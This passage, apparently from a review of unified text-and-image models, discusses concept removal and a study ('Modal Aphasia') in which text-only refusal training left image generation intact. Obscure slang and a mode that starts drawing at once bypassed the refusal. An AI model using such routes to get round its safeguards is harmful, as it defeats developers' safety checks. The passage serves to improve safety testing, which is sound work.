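The two studies' results probably differ because they removed different things from the model. Yao and colleagues removed a way of responding, which is much the same whether the request comes with a picture or a description. A model can retrieve a fact about a person from either the name or the face, and training on the name leaves much of the access through the face intact. To remove faces themselves, *AUVIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the part of the model that processes the picture.

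### Safety changes checked only in text

The gap that produces a wrongly coloured apple can also leave a dangerous ability in place. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Modal Aphasia*, using pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in. They first taught Janus-Pro to draw feet when prompted with the obscure phrase "secondary balance units", chosen to represent a slang term unknown to the developer. They then trained the model in text to refuse requests for pictures of feet.

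The model refused 89% of ordinary requests but only 24% of those that used the obscure phrase. This result alone is weak evidence of a gap between text and images, since a text-only chatbot might also miss unfamiliar slang. Aerni and colleagues found stronger evidence using a mode that makes the model start drawing at once, with no chance to reply in words. In that mode, it could still draw feet. The training had changed the model's reply but not its ability to draw, much as some erasure methods block a concept's name without removing the concept.

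A developer who checked only the written replies would have concluded that the safeguard mostly worked. To verify a text edit or refusal training in a unified model, testers need to examine the model's images, using both prompts that name the target and prompts that don't. They also need to test every way of starting the image generator, including any that skip the written reply or the reasoning.

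Training on text answers can also worsen images it was not meant to affect. *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026) trained unified models on a series of understanding tasks. The models lost only 4.7 to 10.4 percentage points on earlier tasks of this kind, but they could lose most of their ability to generate personalised images. The interference was milder in models with more separate weights for each modality. Image tests after a text edit therefore need to include unrelated images.
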